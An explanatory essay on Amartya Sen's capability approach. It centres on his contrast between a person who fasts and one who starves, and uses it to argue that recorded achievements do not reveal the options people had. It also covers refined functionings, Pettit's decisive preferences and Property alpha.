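# Fasting and starving: why what people achieve does not reveal what they could have chosen

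## Functionings, capability sets and the value of having options

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture and developed it over the following decade, largely in argument with economists who measured well-being by income or satisfaction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme took up the idea as an alternative to ranking countries by income alone, and philosophers have since used it as a foundation for theories of justice.

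The capability approach distinguishes functionings from capability sets. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, being literate, reading, getting to work or taking part in the life of a town. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve, and she lives one of them. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), describes capabilities as what people can do and be, and functionings as what they are achieving.

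Functionings are easily confused with the freedom to achieve them. The political philosopher Susan Okin objected that Sen stretched the word "freedom" too far when he applied it to things like health and nourishment. Sen (2005) replied in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that he had never called being well nourished a freedom. Being well nourished is a functioning, and the freedom is being able to achieve it, whether or not the person uses that ability.

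### Goods and what people can do with them

Sen's usual illustration is a bicycle. A bicycle has the characteristic of being a means of transport, whoever owns it. But Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that two people with identical bicycles may differ greatly in their ability to move about if only one of them is disabled. A list of their possessions would not show this difference, and asking how satisfied they are might not either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a person without legs who finds her bicycle delightful. She has both the good and the pleasure but still lacks transport.

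Disability is only the most visible source of such differences. A person with a fast metabolism needs more food than her neighbour to be equally well nourished. A cyclist needs a passable road. Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame cost more in a rich society than in a poor one.

The gap between means and lives also appears in national statistics. South Africa's national product per head in 1984 was $2,340 and Sri Lanka's was $360, yet life expectancy at birth was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka, according to World Bank figures that Sen (1988) compares in *The Concept of Development*. Part of that gap comes from South Africa's unequal distribution of income, which is a different problem from the one the bicycle illustrates. Household data are more directly relevant, and Robeyns describes a study of a Chilean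 survey in which the economist Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi found that income alone did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition.

### From goods to a capability set

Sen gave these ideas a formal shape in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. The economists Kaushik Basu and Luis López-Calva restate it in *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002). For one person, the achieved functionings are

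*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

which is easiest to read from the inside out. The letter *x* stands for the goods she has. The function *c* turns goods into their characteristics, so that rice becomes energy and protein and a bicycle becomes a means of transport. It is the same for everyone, because a kilo of rice contains the same energy whoever buys it. The function *f* is her way of using those characteristics, and it turns them into functionings. It varies from person to person, and it is partly a matter of choice: she can cook the rice or let it spoil, ride the bicycle or leave it in the shed. What comes out, *b*, is a list of what she is and does.

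She could have bought other goods or used them in other ways. Let *X* be all the bundles of goods within her reach and *F* all the ways of using goods that are open to her. Her capability set is then

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }

A person's capability set contains every result she could achieve by combining any bundle she could afford (from *X*) with any way she could use it (from *F*). A higher wage enlarges *X*, while recovery from an illness may enlarge *F* without changing *X*.

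An invented case illustrates the formula. A woman can afford one of two bundles, either food worth 2,400 kilocalories a day, or food worth 2,000 kilocalories a day and a bicycle. She can use either bundle in two ways. She can work near home, where she covers 2 kilometres and burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, or she can travel for work, which burns 2,400 kilocalories a day and lets her cover 10 kilometres on foot or 40 by bicycle.

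| Goods (*x*) | Way of using them (*f*) | Nourishment | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More food | Works near home | Enough | 2 km |
| More food | Travels | Enough | 10 km |
| Less food and a bicycle | Works near home | Enough | 2 km |
| Less food and a bicycle | Travels | Too little | 40 km |

Four combinations of goods and use produce three different results, because two of the rows have the same result. So *Q* has three members: enough food and 2 kilometres; enough food and 10 kilometres; and too little food and 40 kilometres.

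A neighbour has the same income and access to the same shops, but her disability rules out travelling for work. Her *X* and *c* are the same as the first woman's, but her *F* contains only the first way of using goods, so the only member of her capability set is enough food and 2 kilometres. If the first woman prefers working near home, the two achieve exactly the same functionings, although the first woman has three lives open to her and her neighbour has only one.

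### What an unused option is worth

Whether the neighbour is worse off depends on why freedom matters. Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Nobody disputes that freedom has instrumental value, since a person who can choose among many jobs will probably end up in a better one.

Economists have disagreed about whether freedom has value apart from its results, and the disagreement does not follow the usual political lines. Sen groups Milton Friedman, who defended free choice mainly for how productive it is, with the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who justified individual freedoms under socialist pricing by the income and satisfaction they would yield. On the other side he places James Buchanan, a defender of markets who thought no general instrumental case for democratic procedures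 would succeed, and Karl Marx, for whom people's control over the conditions of their own lives was part of the goal.

Mainstream economists mostly sided with Friedman and Lange, and Sen uses the example of a budget set to show what this position implies. A consumer's budget set contains every bundle of goods she can buy, given her income and the prices. In the standard theory, the value of this set is just the value of the bundle she picks from it, even though the set seems a natural description of how free she is as a consumer. If the set shrinks but still contains her preferred bundle, she counts as exactly as well off as before, even if that bundle is the only one left and she has no choice at all.

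Elementary evaluation is the general name for this procedure: valuing a set of options only by the value of one member, usually the best or the chosen one. (The best and the chosen may differ, since people sometimes choose out of duty and against their own interest, but in both versions a single member decides.) If *v*(*b*) is the value of one combination of functionings, then the best-member version gives the whole set the value

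*V*(*Q*) = the largest *v*(*b*) among the members of *Q*

Suppose the woman in the example puts a value of 10 on eating enough and working near home, 8 on eating enough and walking 10 kilometres, and 5 on going short of food and cycling 40. Under elementary evaluation, her set is worth 10, the value of its best option, and it would still be worth 10 without the other two. Her neighbour's single option is also worth 10 on the same scale, so elementary evaluation ranks the two women as equals. The argument does not depend on these numbers, because removing options from a set cannot lower its maximum as long as the best one stays.

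The economist Erik Schokkaert points out in *The capabilities approach* that if one set of options ranks above another because its best option is better, then that best option alone also ranks above the other set, however many good options the other set contains. This may be tolerable in a measure of how good a life someone will end up with, but it is hard to accept in a measure of freedom, because a person with no choice can count as freer than a person with a wide choice.

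Someone who values freedom only as a means can partly explain why unchosen options matter. People don't always know in advance what they will want, so they have an instrumental reason to keep the budget set large, as a kind of insurance. But that reason no longer applies once a person knows what she wants and has chosen, and in Sen's example the consumer's best bundle is already settled. If she has lost anything, the loss must lie in the choosing itself or in the continued availability of the other options.

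Sen thinks she has lost something, though he puts the claim with some care. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, accepts that when we judge how well someone lives it is mostly right to look at her functionings. He then imagines having four styles of life to choose from, choosing the first, and seeing the other three disappear. He would have chosen the first anyway. It is "not absurd", he writes, to see some loss in his living standard. Two years later he offered a reason: choosing may itself be one of the things that make up a good life, in which case a person who merely ends up with *x* is doing less than a person who chooses *x*. (He also proposed a notation, *x*/*S*, for "*x* chosen from *S*", which keeps the alternatives attached to the outcome.)

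In a later example, a woman called Natasha decides to go out for the evening, but before she can leave, the authorities order her out of the house. She spends the evening as she had planned, yet something has clearly gone wrong. Sen thinks the wrong lies mostly in the process, because other people have forced an action on her, and he holds that capability sets cannot fully capture wrongs of that kind. He adds that her opportunities may also have shrunk, if having alternatives counts as part of an opportunity. Since much of our discomfort may come from the coercion, the case is weaker evidence for the value of unused options than that of the disabled neighbour, whom nobody is coercing.

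A reasonable objection to counting unused options is that some of them seem not to matter. A shopper who can no longer buy a tenth brand of washing powder has lost an option, but it would be odd to say that her life is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with losing the vote. It also reports Sen's view that wiping out malaria in a district enlarges people's capability even though the number of options does not rise (nobody there can choose to live in a malarial area any more).

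Counting options, then, is no replacement for elementary evaluation, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid. Schokkaert describes a theorem that the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published in 1990. They started from three conditions on ranking sets by the freedom they offer:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, namely none.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
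- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them ranks higher.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they force the ranking to depend only on the number of options. The first makes {a} and {c} equal. By the third, adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Similarly, {b} and {d} are equal, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So any two pairs rank equally, whatever they contain, and the same reasoning extends to larger sets. Sen rejected the first condition. Someone made to do something pleasant and someone made to do something awful both have no choice, but he does not regard them as equally free, because how good the options are and what the person would prefer both matter.

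There are many ways to weight unused options between giving them no weight and giving them all the same weight, and no formula is generally accepted. But anyone who collects data faces a difficulty even if only some unused options matter to how well off a person is.

### What the records contain

Surveys and administrative records mostly contain *b*, such as what people ate, where they lived and how long they stayed in school, so *Q* has to come from somewhere else. Basu and López-Calva give the example of a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida. He may have preferred Poland, lacked the fare or been refused an American visa, and knowing only that he was in Poland doesn't tell us which.

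They also describe a party where a hundred guests share ten chairs, and one chair stays empty all evening because most people like to stand and talk. On a train, a hundred passengers hold tickets for a compartment with ten seats, and one seat stays empty for the whole journey because everyone is too polite to grab it. A record of who sat and who stood would be the same in both places. Each guest at the party was free to sit, but Basu and López-Calva argue that it would be wrong to say that all the passengers were, since many of those standing wanted the last seat.

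In some cases, what people achieved seems to come close to showing what they could have chosen. Life expectancy measures an achievement, but Sen is willing to treat it as a rough guide to freedom as well, because people who can live longer nearly always choose to. That inference depends on knowing what almost everyone would choose. It is much less secure for food, since some people who could eat go hungry on purpose. Sen's best-known example compares a person who fasts with one who starves.

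## Sen's example of the person who fasts and the person who starves

Sen described the two people in March 1985, near the end of his Cambridge lectures on the standard of living. He had just asked his audience to imagine four styles of life, three of which disappear, and he used the two people as an illustration. Both are starving, and Sen stipulates that they are undernourished to the same extent. One is very poor and has no alternative. The other is fasting, because he starves by choice, being "very religious in a particular style".

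At that point Sen used the example only to show that a judgement of someone's living standard should not rest entirely on her achievements, though he accepted that it should rest mostly on them. He was firmer by August 1987, when he said in his Marshall Lecture to the European Economic Association in Copenhagen that anyone who evaluates economic achievements has to distinguish the person who fasts from the person who starves involuntarily. He also said that to fast is to go without food while being able to eat, so someone who loses the chance to eat can no longer fast. The two words can therefore describe the same physical state, and which one is correct depends on whether the person could have eaten.

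### The argument in four steps

Sen doesn't set the example out as a formal argument, but it is easy to put it into that shape:

1. The two people have the same nutritional functioning.
2. Their situations differ in a way that an evaluation should register.
3. A measure that depends only on nutritional functioning gives the same score to any two people whose nutritional functioning is the same.
4. So a measure of that kind is inadequate.

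Step 3 is arithmetic. Write *n* for a person's state of nourishment, and let the measure be *M* = *g*(*n*), where *g* is any rule for turning nourishment into a score. If *n* is the same for both people, *g*(*n*) is too. Suppose both live on 1,100 kilocalories a day and have lost the same share of their body weight. They might both score "severe" under one rule and 0.3 under another, but no rule can give them different scores. More frequent weighings and better blood tests would not help, because they only describe *n* in finer detail. The argument therefore depends on its first two steps.

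The claim that their situations differ is fairly modest. The religious man may still be in pain or close to death, and it may be that nobody has wronged the poor woman. In the Marshall Lecture, Sen distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people or the state, from positive freedom, what a person can actually do. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low may have full negative freedom, since nobody has stopped him from looking for better work, but lack the positive freedom to avoid hunger. The poor woman may be in that position. This makes her a clearer example than Natasha, whom the authorities ordered out of her house, because coercion can't explain our unease about the poor woman's situation.

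The words "should register" are vague. Sen lists three things that people tend to confuse: how much freedom someone has, how much that freedom contributes to their own well-being, and how much it counts in judging whether a society is good or an action right. The two people obviously differ in how much freedom they have. Whether this difference affects their well-being depends on the disputed question of whether unused options add to well-being. But someone who thinks they add nothing could still accept that the difference matters to a government, which has a reason to send food to the poor woman and much less reason to send it to a man with a full larder.

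For some purposes, the difference doesn't matter. A nurse deciding how quickly either patient can safely start eating again needs to know the state of the patient's body, but not how it came about. The conclusion in step 4 should therefore be qualified to say that a measure of nourishment is inadequate for judging how free people are or how well their society has treated them, and perhaps for judging how well off they are.

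### Would a longer list of achievements separate them?

Step 1 covers only nourishment, but the religious man is also keeping a religious observance, and he may be taking part in the life of a congregation and controlling what he eats. These are functionings too. A critic can therefore accept the whole argument and reply that it counts only against measures of nourishment. If the evaluator adds observance to the list, the man's achievements become (undernourished, observant) and the woman's become (undernourished, not observant), so the evaluator can distinguish the two people without considering their options.

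Whether this reply succeeds depends on what goes on the list. One test is whether an observer could establish an item without knowing what else the person could have done. Saying prayers at dusk and sitting in a temple with other worshippers both pass. Controlling one's diet fails, because the poor woman may eat as little and as regularly as the man, and the only reason to deny that she controls her diet is that she could not have eaten more. Keeping a fast also fails, given what Sen says about the word. Ticking a box marked "fasting" on a survey form already implies that the person could have eaten more. If the longer list relies on items like these, it separates the two people only because the items already contain information about their options.

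The items that pass the check do expose a weakness in Sen's example, because he has not held everything else constant, but this is easy to repair. Suppose that the poor woman belongs to the same religion as the man, says the same prayers at the same hours, sits in the same temple and is just as calm. Her calm isn't far-fetched, since earlier in the Cambridge lectures Sen describes someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Every item that an observer could establish without looking at options is now the same for both people, yet only the man could go home and eat.

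It is harder to match the two people over time than to match their prayers. Most fasts end, so a year-long record would probably show the religious man eating normally for most of the year while the poor woman stayed hungry. A critic who lengthens the record, instead of the list, can therefore tell most real fasters from most real starvers without mentioning options, which is a good practical reason to follow people over time. The measure still fails in principle, because a man might fast for as long as the record runs, or break his fast on the day that relief reaches the woman.

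Another way to lengthen the list of functionings is to add choosing, which Sen suggests is itself part of a good life. He cites Aristotle, who thought that lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that this is one way human beings differ from them. If choosing is a functioning, the religious man achieves something that the poor woman doesn't. Adding choosing makes the options explicit, because nobody can choose to starve without having an alternative. Sen thinks the difference between counting choosing separately and writing the alternatives into the description of the outcome, as his formal remedy does, is largely one of presentation.

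The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capability approach, is reluctant to count choosing separately from functioning. Crocker explains in *Functioning and Capability* that she sees choosing without functioning as fit for disembodied angels, and functioning without choosing as less than human, like a sleeper's digestion. If she is right, treating the man's fast as the woman's starvation plus an act of choice is a little misleading, because the two share a bodily condition but are doing different things from the start. Step 1 is still true on this view, but only because it is restricted to nourishment.

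### What food does for people who choose nothing

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen gave too much weight to choice. In *Equality of What?* (1990, online 2016), Cohen accepted that an evaluator should look at what goods do for people as well as at the goods themselves. But he thought that much of what goods do for people does not depend on their choices. Food enables an adult to decide whether to be well nourished, and it also nourishes him. An infant makes no such decision but benefits from being fed as much as anyone does.

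Sen's contrast between fasting and starving applies only to people who are able to choose, which excludes infants. Two equally undernourished babies could live in different households, one with no food and the other with plenty, where the parents are fasting and have decided that the baby should go without as well. The two sets of parents would differ in the way that Sen's two people do, but the second baby would not be fasting and would be no freer than the first. The harm to each baby would be her hunger. Even for people who can choose, having a choice adds to the benefit of being fed and cannot replace it.

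Cohen's point also counts against measuring options alone. Such a measure would give the religious man the same score as a neighbour with the same income and the same full larder who eats three meals a day. That can't be right if hunger harms the body whether or not a person has chosen it. An evaluator therefore needs records of both outcomes and options. Sen never proposed ignoring functionings, and his example should not be read as an argument for replacing records of outcomes with records of options.

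Cohen went further and accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of human life, in which things go well for people only to the extent that they actively bring them about. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, agrees that the charge would be damaging if accurate, but defends Sen by arguing that a person can be free without doing anything. His main example comes from Sen. A patient who refused a treatment is now unconscious. The doctors think the treatment would improve his chances, but they respect his refusal. The patient makes no choice at the time, yet what happens to him depends on what he prefers. Pettit calls this having a decisive preference.

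A person's preference between A and B is decisive only if she would get A by preferring A and B by preferring B. Pettit points out that if getting what one prefers were enough, a prisoner could make himself free just by coming to prefer prison.

This seems a good answer to the charge of athleticism. A man whose family cooks for him, and would stop if he asked, is free to eat or fast without exerting himself. The answer works less well for the infants. Pettit says that someone who functions well only because other people make it happen has good fortune, not capability, and this fairly describes a well-fed baby. Her good fortune is still worth a great deal to her, so Cohen's basic observation still holds.

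### Harder cases

Pettit's condition also gives a usable test for distinguishing fasting from starving. An undernourished person is fasting if she would have eaten had she preferred to, and starving if she would have gone without either way. This test classifies Sen's two people correctly, but some other people are harder to classify.

A prisoner on hunger strike is a fairly easy case to classify. If the guards bring meals and he sends them back, he is fasting, because he could have eaten if he had preferred to, however few other freedoms he has. If the guards stop bringing meals, he is starving, even if he continues his protest. If they force-feed him, he is better nourished but has fewer options, and measuring his nourishment would show only the improvement. If he leaves instructions and then loses consciousness, doctors who follow them still let his preference decide what happens, as they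 did for the unconscious patient.

Pettit argues that being able to get what you prefer does not make you free if you can get it only because someone more powerful allows it and could stop allowing it at will. If the guards can bring or withhold meals as they please, then on his view the prisoner was not free to eat today, even though he could have eaten. It is accurate to say that he is fasting, but the word suggests more freedom than he has.

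A parent who skips meals so that a child can eat is a much more common case. *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding* quotes an interview participant in Timor-Leste who said, "Adults can eat or not eat, but children must not go hungry." Some of the food-insecure mothers in *Food Insecurity and Coping Mechanisms* cut their own portions, skipped meals or ate only after their children had finished. A mother interviewed for *I'm Doing the Best that I Can* said of her children, "I'll do without before I let them." A parent like this has food in the house and would have eaten it if she had preferred to, so the test classes her as fasting, though that hardly seems the right word.

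Asking whether a mother could have eaten is an inadequate test because it covers only her own food, whereas a capability set contains combinations of outcomes. A poor mother can either eat and leave her child hungry or go hungry and feed her child. A mother who fasts for religious reasons has those two options and can also feed both. Both mothers could have eaten, so the test doesn't detect this difference. Survey questions about why someone went without food can reveal part of it.

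How bad her alternative is also matters, since Sen judges freedom by the quality of the options as well as their number. One of the mothers in *I'm Doing the Best that I Can* thought that the government would take her children away if they went without food, and added, "But I can be hungry." She could physically have eaten her children's share, but it would be strange to count that option in favour of her freedom.

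Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* treats poets who starve in garrets as attaining their capabilities as free human beings if they choose to starve and society does not force them to. Suppose that a poet could eat properly by taking a job as a clerk. He can choose (poet, hungry) or (clerk, fed) but not (poet, fed), just as the mother cannot choose (both fed). Many people would still judge the two cases differently. Someone who calls the poet free and the mother unfree must be relying on the judgement that a clerk's life is bearable and a child's hunger is not. That judgement seems sensible, but it is about what the options are worth, so two people could agree on every option open to the poet and still disagree about whether he is fasting for his art or simply poor.

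A devout man has vowed to eat nothing for a week, and during that week a famine leaves him with no way of getting food. He gets exactly what he prefers, but he would have gone without food even if he had preferred to eat, so the test counts him as starving. Sen reaches the same conclusion: "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice." He thinks such a man loses something real, since the man may prefer fasting to eating normally and still not want to starve without the option of eating.

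The case depends on whether the man himself could have got food, which can't be determined from the amount of food in the district alone. According to Sen, many of the major modern famines took place while food was fairly plentiful, and some while supplies were at a peak, because groups such as landless labourers and fishermen had lost the means to obtain food.

Still, the verdict is a little hard on the devout man, who would have refused bread if someone had offered it, as his hungry neighbours would not. He intends to fast but does not have the option of eating, and his priest might well tell him that he has kept his vow. The verdict also has an odd consequence. Suppose that he begins with a full larder and thieves empty it on the third day, while he is at prayer. If he has no other way of getting food, then on Sen's account he stops fasting and starts to starve at that moment, although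 he behaves just as before and does not know that the food is gone.

People can also be wrong in the other direction, like a hungry woman who doesn't know that a relief kitchen has opened a mile away and would feed her if she asked. She had the option of eating if an option is any result she would reach by some series of steps within her power, but not if she must also know how to obtain it. Pettit's test favours the stricter reading. She already prefers to eat and is not eating, so her preference is not decisive, and it would be absurd to say that she is fasting. But describing her only as starving hides the most useful fact about her situation, that someone could end her hunger by telling her about the kitchen. If a relief agency recorded her as having no access to food, it might build a second kitchen instead of putting up a sign to the first.

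Anorexia nervosa is probably the hardest case. People with this eating disorder restrict what they eat, often because they intensely fear gaining weight. A woman with anorexia may have money, a full fridge and a family that begs her to eat. In the notation of capability sets, *X*, the goods within her reach, includes enough food. It is unclear whether *F*, the ways of using those goods that are open to her, really includes eating it.

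She may want to eat, sit down to a meal and find that she can't. Her preference is then not decisive, and she is closer to the poor woman than to the religious man. But she may instead not want to eat, though she could if she wanted to. By Pettit's test, she is then fasting, even though the illness may be the reason she doesn't want to eat. Pettit assumes that a person's hypothetical choices give her power only if they express something about her actual nature. That leaves open whether the illness is part of her nature or an obstacle to it, which we can't settle by listing the food available to her.

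A rule that discounted every preference a person did not form for herself might leave no one in Sen's example who counts as fasting. It would let us say that the woman with anorexia is not really choosing, but the religious man may have learned to value fasting from his parents, long before he could have questioned it. Sen himself names religion as one of the ways social conditioning can reconcile people to deprivation.

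## Refined functionings: describing an outcome together with its alternatives

Sen records the difference between fasting and starving in the description of the outcome itself. He writes *x*/*S* for "*x* chosen from *S*", where *S* is the menu, the set of options from which a person makes a particular choice. He calls an outcome described this way a refined functioning.

### The notation at work

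Suppose there are only two things a person might do, eat normally or eat little. The religious man's menu is *S* = {eat normally, eat little}, and the poor woman's is *T* = {eat little}. Both eat little, so their unrefined functioning is the same. The man's refined functioning is eat little/*S*, which is fasting, and the woman's is eat little/*T*, which is starvation. If thieves empty the man's larder, his refined functioning changes to eat little/*T*, even though he eats no less than before.

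Saying that the woman chose from *T* is a little odd, since nobody can really choose from a menu of one. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* treats a person who faces a single option as forced to end up with it, and that is the natural way to read eat little/*T*.

Adding two people who eat normally gives all four refined functionings that these two options allow:

| Person | Outcome | Menu |
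|---|---|---|
| Religious man | Eats little | Eat normally, eat little |
| Poor woman | Eats little | Eat little |
| Neighbour with a full larder | Eats normally | Eat normally, eat little |
| Prisoner whom guards force-feed | Eats normally | Eat normally |

Recording both outcomes and menus distinguishes all four of these people, whereas recording only outcomes sorts them into two groups and recording only menus sorts them into three.

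Sen also thinks that refinement makes elementary evaluation more defensible. Without refinement, the woman with three possible lives ranked equal to her disabled neighbour, but the two women no longer have the same functioning once the description includes their alternatives. An evaluator might give 11 to working near home with two alternatives and 10 to working near home with none. The evaluator can still value each set by what the person chose from it, because the chosen functioning now includes how much choice the person had.

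However, the notation gives no reason why the alternatives should add 1 point instead of 0.1 or 5, so all the difficulties of valuing unused options remain. It also increases the number of things to value. Three options can form seven different menus, but they produce twelve refined functionings, because each option appears on four of the menus. In general, *n* options produce *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) refined functionings, which for ten options is 5,120.

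Nobody could value every refined functioning separately, so an evaluator needs some general rule. One obvious rule is that *x*/*S* is worth at least as much as *x*/*T* whenever *S* includes everything in *T*. Even this is open to doubt, since a man struggling to keep a fast may find it easier with no food in the house.

### Choosing as a functioning

Sen's other way of recording the difference is to count choosing itself as a functioning. The economists Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert suggest including "exercising choice over what one eats" in the list of functionings.

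A yes-or-no entry for choosing distinguishes the religious man from the poor woman as well as writing in the menu does. The two methods give different results for the poor mother and the mother who fasts for religious reasons. Each exercises choice over what she eats, so the entry is the same for both. Their refined functionings differ, because only the religious mother's menu contains the option in which both she and her child eat. An evaluator could expand the entry to "chose to go hungry when she could have fed both", but it would then include the relevant part of the menu and be equivalent to *x*/*S*.

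In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) later placed both methods within a broader distinction. He argued that people may care about how a choice comes about as well as what results from it. He called the final result alone a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process that led to it a comprehensive outcome.

Who does the choosing is one part of the process that can matter. In Basu and López-Calva's train example, a passenger who is too polite to grab the last seat may be delighted if the others insist that she have it. Whether she grabs the seat or is given it, she sits and they stand, so the culmination outcome is the same. The comprehensive outcomes differ because they include who made the choice, and she may strongly prefer being given the seat.

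The set of options is therefore only one part of a comprehensive outcome. The poor woman and a woman whose relatives have locked her in a room without food both have the refined functioning eat little/*T*, but only the second is the victim of a crime. As in Natasha's case, the set of options doesn't fully capture the wrong, so including that set in the outcome doesn't help.

Sen's other reason for attending to the act of choosing is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. A man who can't decide whether to continue his fast must still eat or not eat when dinner arrives. If he leaves the food, his refined functioning is eat little/*S*, just as it would be if he had no doubts. The notation shows that he had an alternative and did not take it, but we can't infer that he thought it was worse.

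### The reader who gives up *The Times*

Putting the menu into the outcome also affects the theory of rational choice. Economists often judge whether someone chooses rationally by comparing what she picks from different menus, and one of their most common tests is Property alpha. Write *C*(*S*) for whatever a person chooses from *S*. Property alpha is the condition that

if *x* is in *C*(*S*), and *T* is a part of *S* that contains *x*, then *x* is in *C*(*T*).

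Under this condition, a diner who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and fish should still pick soup when the fish runs out. Anyone who ranks the options in a fixed order and always takes the highest one available will satisfy the condition, because removing an option she didn't choose doesn't change which one she ranks highest.

With three options, four menus offer a real choice: one with all three options and three with two. A person who always picks exactly one option could respond to these menus in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. Only six of these patterns satisfy Property alpha, one for each way of ranking the three options.

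Sen gives a case in which a sensible person violates Property alpha. A man reads *The Times*, which he prefers to other newspapers and to reading no newspaper. The government then insists that people read nothing except the "authentic" stories in *The Times*. The man may respond by reading another newspaper or, if that becomes impossible, none at all. He would then be choosing no paper over *The Times*, even though he chose *The Times* when he could also have read another paper or none. His choice is sensible because reading *The Times*, once just his habit, would now look like obedience.

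Fasting can produce the same pattern, but only if there is a third option. If the devout man can only eat little, he does so whatever he thinks about it, and Property alpha is satisfied automatically. But suppose he can also leave the district. When he can eat normally, eat little or leave, he stays and eats little. When a famine removes the option of eating normally, he leaves, because staying and eating little would now be starving rather than fasting.

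If we describe these choices in refined form, the violations disappear. The newspaper reader originally chose *The Times*/*S*. After the ban he turned down *The Times*/*T*, which is a different item, so he has not changed his mind. But Property alpha applies only when the same item is on two menus, and an item whose description includes its menu can be on only one. All 24 patterns of choice therefore satisfy the property. Sen accepts this, and writes that in the refined formulation Property alpha "demands nothing at all".

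### Whether refinement is trivial

A critic may say that this makes refinement a trick, because if every change of menu creates a new set of items, no pattern of choices can count against anyone's rationality. Suppose a diner picks salad when the menu is soup, salad or fish, but picks soup when the fish runs out. He could say that soup is a different dish when fish is not on the menu. Most people would think he was muddled, or would at least want to know why the fish mattered.

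Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that Property alpha can't settle the matter by itself, because we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as his aims, his values or the norms he follows. The newspaper reader seems consistent and the diner doesn't because we can see why the ban matters to the reader but not why the fish would matter to the diner.

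I think this is right as far as it goes, but it leaves a lot of room for excuses, since an ingenious person can nearly always think of a reason afterwards.

 

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) propose a stricter approach, which they call norm-conditional rationalizability. The analyst starts with a norm that specifies which options a person must not choose from each menu, removes those options, and checks whether a single ranking explains the person's choices among the rest.

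Suppose the norm on the train is that nobody takes the last free seat. A passenger who can stand, take a window seat or take an aisle seat chooses the window. When only the window seat is free, she stands. This violates Property alpha, but once the analyst excludes the last free seat from her options, her choices fit a simple ranking of window, aisle, standing. Another passenger stands when two seats are free and takes the last one when only one is left. No ranking can reconcile his behaviour with the norm, because he took a seat that the norm forbids. Choices can therefore again show that a person is not following a ranking within the norm, provided that the analyst has to state the norm before looking at them.

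The newspaper case fits this approach less well, because the reader cares about why his menu shrank. If a printers' strike had stopped all the other newspapers, he would have had the same two options, *The Times* or no paper, and he would probably have kept reading *The Times*. The notation *The Times*/*T* describes both situations, and a norm that refers only to menus would also treat them alike. The government's ban distinguishes them, and it is part of the comprehensive outcome. Sen's example is therefore better evidence that the process of choice matters than that the menu does.

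The charge of triviality is less serious for someone judging how well people live. She isn't trying to predict their choices, so she can manage without Property alpha. She does need a reason to value eat little/*S* and eat little/*T* differently, and she has one because the religious man can stop fasting whenever he likes. A shopper who loses a tenth brand of washing powder also gets a new refined functioning, but the evaluator can give the old and new ones the same value.

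### Refining a second time

Sen noticed another difficulty. Once we have described someone's functionings in refined form, we can ask which other refined functionings she could have chosen. If the answer matters, it seems we should add it to the description. We can then ask the same question about the new description, and so on without end.

The repetition is harmless as long as the menu is fixed. The religious man could have chosen either "eat little/*S*" or "eat normally/*S*". Anyone who knows *S* can list these options, so adding the list to the description gives no new information, and neither does repeating the step.

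But people sometimes choose their menus. Suppose the religious man gives away all his food on the first day of his fast so that he can't weaken later, and he has no other way to get food. By the third day his refined functioning is eat little/*T*, the same as the poor woman's. Asking the question a second time now reveals a real difference, because he could have kept the larger menu and she never had it. Asking again might lead back to an earlier decision, such as joining the religious order that recommended giving the food away.

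These questions come to an end because nobody makes infinitely many decisions, but an evaluator still has to decide how far back to go, and that depends on her purpose. For an aid worker deciding whom to feed today, the man's present menu is enough, and he needs food as much as the woman does. Someone asking whether his society has treated him fairly would want to know how he came to have that menu. Sen thought these formal problems were interesting but probably not very important.

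### The outcome, the set or the pair

An evaluator could look at what people achieve, at their capability sets, or at both. Defenders of capability sets have often claimed that their approach takes account of freedom without losing any information. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey disputed the claim about information and argued for evaluating achievements and capability sets together.

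The claim would be correct if everyone chose the best option in their set and the evaluator knew how to rank the options. If a woman could choose among three lives worth 10, 8 and 5, the evaluator could then infer from the set that she was living the one worth 10. But supporters of the capability approach usually insist that people do not always choose what is best for their own well-being, because they may act from duty or faith, or make a mistake. If so, a woman with that set might be living any of the three lives.

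Decancq and colleagues restate Fleurbaey's argument with Ann and Bob. Bob can do everything Ann can and more, but Ann ends up with the better life. For example, Ann might be able to work near home or walk to work, while Bob could do either of those or cycle long distances on too little food. If Ann works near home, which is worth 10, and Bob cycles, which is worth 5, Ann has the better outcome even though Bob has the better set of options. Fleurbaey's argument does not depend on deciding which of them is worse off. Someone who saw only their sets would not know that Ann had the better outcome, and so would not see that there was a question to decide.

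But losing information is a fault only if the information matters. Someone who thinks that adults are fully responsible for what they do with their options could say that Bob's 5 is his own business. Schokkaert calls this a pure *ex ante* view, meaning that it judges people's situations before they choose. To answer it, Fleurbaey needs a further argument that achievements matter. He argues that judging people only by their options is harsh, because people are often bad at making decisions.

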